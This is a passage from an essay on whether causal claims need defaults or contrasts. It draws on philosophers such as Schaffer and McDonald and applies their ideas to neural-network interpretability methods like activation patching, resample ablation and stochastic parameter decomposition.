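One solution is to name the alternative value in the causal claim. Suppose a bell rings if F is green or blue. C, the middle cell at the start, is blue, and the bell rings. If C had been red, F would have been yellow and the bell would not have rung. If C had been green, F would have been blue and the bell would still have rung. So C's being blue rather than red caused the bell to ring, but C's being blue rather than green did not.

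Hall discusses this use of "rather than". Jonathan Schaffer goes further in *Contrastive Causation* (2005), arguing that causal relations always involve a contrast for both the cause and the effect: *c* rather than *C\** causes *e* rather than *E\**.

Activation patching already works this way. The earlier experiment with "The manager" and "The managers" tests whether the singular activation, rather than the plural one, makes the model favour "is" rather than "are". Neither activation has to be a default.

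Philosophers dispute whether ordinary causal claims contain hidden contrasts. *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* (2015) examines four of Schaffer's arguments that the truth of "*c* causes *e*" depends on context, including one based on puzzles about causal chains. A patching result doesn't depend on who is right about the word "cause", as long as the researcher reports the contrasts for both the cause and the effect.

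Causal chains require care, though. Suppose an attention head writes a value *w* = 1, a neuron's activation is *w* + 2, and the model answers "yes" if that activation is above 1.

| Contrast tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Write of 1 rather than 0 | The neuron is 3 rather than 2 |
| Neuron at 3 rather than 0 | The answer is "yes" rather than "no" |
| Write of 1 rather than 0 | The answer is "yes" either way |

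The last row shows that there is no causal chain from the write to the answer for this contrast, although the first two rows look like one. The neuron's value changes from 3 to 2 in one of those two tests and from 3 to 0 in the other. A researcher who traces a circuit one link at a time should therefore check that the contrasts match, or test the whole chain at once.

### Which alternatives are possible?

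A phrase such as "not red" can hide a choice of contrast. In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, the philosopher Jenn McDonald describes a pigeon, Alice, who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. Alice sees a scarlet chip and pecks.

Whether the chip's being red caused Alice to peck depends on which colours the chip could have been. If we hold the factory's output fixed, every red chip is scarlet and every other chip is cyan. Alice would then peck at any red chip, so the chip's being red caused her to peck. But if the chip could have been any colour, it could have been crimson, and Alice would not have pecked, so "red" is too general to be the cause.

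McDonald concludes that causation and the accuracy of a causal model are both relative to a set of possibilities, which McDonald calls a modal profile. The set of prompts in a patching experiment plays much the same role as the factory. If every plural noun in the prompts ends in "s", the experiment can't show whether a component responds to plurals or to a final "s". Adding "children" and "people" widens the set of possibilities and can reverse the conclusion.

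The modal profile also affects how many variables a model should have. In another of McDonald's examples, one switch controls two lamps. One lamp is on when the switch is up, and the other when it is down. If we hold the wiring fixed, the lamps can't both be on, so a single variable should represent them. If we allow for an extra piece of wire, they can both be on, so we need two variables.

We face the same choice with the small network that computes the larger of two numbers, because no input makes both hidden neurons positive. One variable for the difference between the two inputs would be enough to describe the states that inputs can produce, but we need a variable for each neuron to describe the states that interventions can produce.

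### Reporting effects over a range

Instead of choosing one alternative, we can report what happens across many. On the input (5, 3), replacing Y₁ with any value *v* gives the output

$$Z(v) = 4 + \tfrac{1}{2}v$$

The results of the zero, mean and resample ablations of Y₁ are three points on this line, although they seemed to conflict over whether Y₁ raises or lowers the output. Each extra unit of Y₁ adds half a unit to the output, and the shift argument doesn't affect that slope.

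Real components rarely give straight lines, and nobody can plot the response to every value of a vector with thousands of entries. Resample ablation takes a sample instead. If Y(v) is the output with the value *v* inserted, and *D* is the distribution of values over some reference inputs, the average effect of the actual value *a* is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim D}\,[\,Y(a) - Y(v)\,]$$

This formula doesn't treat any value as the component's absence. However, an average can hide large effects. If half of the replacement values raise the output by 3 and the other half lower it by 3, the average effect is zero, even though every replacement changes the output. Reporting the spread as well as the average avoids this problem.

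The choice of *D* still matters. The French-word neuron described earlier would have a large average effect on a French sentence if the replacement values came from English text, but perhaps a small one if they came from a French novel. Sampling from a distribution can also understate the importance of components whose values barely vary. Resampling the massive activations in Llama2-7B from the same token position should have little effect, although the model can't work without them. A test of whether a network needs a component's usual contribution has to include replacement values that ordinary inputs never produce.

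Resampling one component at a time can also create combinations of values that no input produces. On the input (5, 3), for example, replacing Y₂ with its value from the input (2, 6) sets Y₂ to 4 but leaves Y₁ at 2. Drawing both neurons' values from the same reference input avoids this, but it no longer measures the effect of either neuron by itself.

### Blanchard and Schaffer's case against defaults

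Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argue in their chapter *Cause without Default* (2017) that we don't need defaults. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, defaults introduce unclarities, fail to solve the problems they were meant to solve, and don't fit the most plausible accounts of how norms affect thinking in general.

Fischer explains the objection that defaults can depend on many conflicting standards. Blanchard and Schaffer complain that defaults "come close to a free parameter" in an otherwise precise theory. The psychological objection is that people may blame rule-breakers because a bias interferes with their concept of causation, rather than because the concept itself contains norms.

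Their remedy for stories with matching equations is to improve at least one of the models. They require a model to include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of a situation, but don't define what makes structure essential. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* proposes a definition.

In one story, Assassin decides not to poison the coffee, but Bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Let P be 1 if there is poison, A be 1 if there is an antidote, and S be 1 if the victim survives. The simplest model has the equation S = (not P) or A. This has the same form as the equation for a window that breaks when two rocks hit it together, with "no poison" and "antidote" in place of the two throws. Yet both throws seem to be causes of the window breaking, while the antidote doesn't seem to be a cause of the victim's survival.

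McDonald adds a variable, N, for whether the antidote neutralises any poison:

- N = P and A
- S = not P or N

McDonald uses Hitchcock's earlier definition, from 2001. To test whether the antidote is a cause, we follow a route of arrows from the antidote to survival. We may change variables outside that route, provided that the variables on it keep their actual values.

In the simple model, we can suppose that there is poison. The victim then survives only because of the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause. In the improved model, the route from the antidote to survival passes through N. Supposing that there is poison would change N from 0 to 1, which the definition forbids. Without poison, the victim survives with or without the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause.

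McDonald calls N a partially mediating variable. Poison affects survival both through N and directly, because both P and N appear in the equation for S. When a thrown rock breaks a window, the rock's hitting the window fully mediates between the throw and the breaking, because the throw has no other way to affect the window. McDonald adds a condition, Evident Mediation, which requires a model to include every partially mediating variable but allows it to leave out fully mediating ones.

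Evident Mediation also explains why the standard model of Suzy and Billy throwing rocks needs a variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle. Without that variable, both throws count as causes. The condition is therefore useful beyond the stories that led philosophers to introduce defaults.

### What do defenders of defaults reply?

The staged rescue, in which a friend adds poison only because the antidote is already there, is harder for McDonald. Even with a variable for neutralisation, the antidote counts as a cause of survival. McDonald suggests accepting this result. The antidote did have to be strong enough to neutralise the poison, and we may be reluctant to call it a cause because we are reluctant to praise the person who gave it. McDonald concedes that theories with defaults have an advantage for anyone who is sure that the antidote wasn't a cause.

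The automaton gives a similar result. The model already includes every cell, so no structure is missing. Under Hitchcock's 2001 definition, B's being red is a cause of F's being green, since the definition lets us hold Q at yellow and follow the route through P. The definition gives a verdict without defaults, but it doesn't distinguish preemption from a short circuit.

Fischer accepts much of the criticism of defaults but thinks they help clarify disagreements. If two people disagree about what caused an outcome, they can compare their lists of defaults within a shared model, and may find that they agree about the equations and disagree only about what is normal. Two researchers who choose different baselines for the same network could use the same method to find where they disagree.

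Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, doubts that either side can succeed, arguing that rankings of normality face counterexamples and predict conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgments are firm. Nappo concludes that no theory of this general kind can fully account for token causation, although the equations are still useful for representing how things depend on one another.

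### Finding the parts by removing them

We know all of a neural network's equations, but to improve a causal model of it, Evident Mediation also requires us to know which variables to include. Suppose a model has one variable for the residual stream before a layer and one for the stream after it. The new stream depends on both the old stream and the layer's write, so the write is a partial mediator and we should include it. But we could treat the write as one vector, as a sum over neurons, or as a sum over other directions, and the equations don't determine which division is best.

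Parameter decomposition tries to find the division by splitting up the network's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes an earlier method, APD (attribution-based parameter decomposition), which looks for parts that must add up to the original weights. Each part should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any input. On each input, APD selects the most important parts, runs the network with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output.

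Stochastic Parameter Decomposition replaces this fixed selection with removal to a random degree. It divides each weight matrix into very simple parts, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes in one direction. For every part, a small auxiliary network estimates an importance *g* between 0 and 1 on the current input. The method then multiplies the part by

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

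where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength. A part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training rewards low importance but penalises any change in the network's output, so a part should get a low score only if the network can do without any amount of it.

Removing parts by random amounts can reveal that they cancel out. Suppose one part contributes +4 to an output and another contributes −4. The total is 0 whether both are kept or both are removed, which might suggest that neither matters. But if the method keeps 30% of the positive part and 80% of the negative one, the total becomes 1.2 − 3.2 = −2, so the parts can't both have an importance of 0.

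In tests on small networks with known mechanisms, the method identified those mechanisms better than APD did. It was also less sensitive to its settings, could decompose somewhat larger and more complex networks, and avoided a problem in which the learned parts shrink. These results show that the method can find the right parts in toy models where the answer is known, but they don't show that language models have a similarly clear answer.

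Random tests can miss rare combinations of removals. If ten parts all have an importance of 0, the chance that a single test removes at least 90% of each is one in ten billion. A newer method, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), is stricter and requires every subset of parts that includes the causally important ones to be sufficient to compute the output. A single harmful combination of removals would therefore be a failure.

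Neither method needs a default activation, but both still use zero to represent the absence of a part. The meaning of zero depends on how we divide the weights. A weight of 3 could be a single part or the sum of 5 and −2. Removing the first part leaves 0 in one case and −2 in the other. The problem resembles the shift argument against zero ablation, but it has a principled answer. The requirement to use as few parts as possible favours the single part, because the network would need both 5 and −2 to reproduce a weight of 3.

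That requirement doesn't settle cases of preemption. In the simplified name-mover model, the main heads and the backup heads are each sufficient for the answer "Mary" with or without the other group, so both meet the stricter standard. Both groups are also equally small sets of important parts, so nothing identifies the main heads as the ones that produced the answer.

### What survives without a default?

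If a component has no default, we can still say that an effect depends on it, as long as we specify which of its values we are comparing. We can also still predict and control the effect. If we know that the network answers "yes" when a neuron's activation N is above about 1.67, we can predict its answer for any value of N. An engineer who wants it to answer "no" can set N to 1 without knowing whether N's default is 0, 1 or the mean.

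Omissions are harder to describe. Suppose a model gives the wrong name when an attention head gives "Mary" a weight of only 0.05. A weight of 0.9 might have produced the right answer, but the head's weights must sum to one, so the extra 0.85 has to come from other tokens. Taking it from a sink with a tiny value vector would have a different effect from taking it from "John". The head's failure to attend to "Mary" is therefore a cause only relative to some other distribution of its attention.

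McDonald discusses an omission with the same structure. The Prince of Wales agrees to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. The greenhouse and the tearoom are so far apart, and open so briefly, that he can't do both. Relative to those constraints, eating biscuits caused the plant to die, since the only alternative was to water it. If he could have done both, eating biscuits was irrelevant to the plant's death.

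What people call "the" cause also depends on why they are asking, as it did with the hospital generators. Someone who wants to repair a model's error may call a faulty component the cause, while someone who wants to know why the error occurred on one prompt but not a similar one may name an unusual word in the prompt.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causation could be relative to both a model and defaults, and on McDonald's view it is relative to a set of possibilities. This doesn't make causation a matter of opinion. McDonald argues that once we have fixed the possibilities, it isn't up to us what causes what. On the input (5, 3), Y₁ being 2 rather than 0 raised the small network's output by 1, and Y₁ being 2 rather than 7 lowered it by 2.5. Two researchers who each reported one of these results would not disagree, because they would be comparing 2 with different alternatives.
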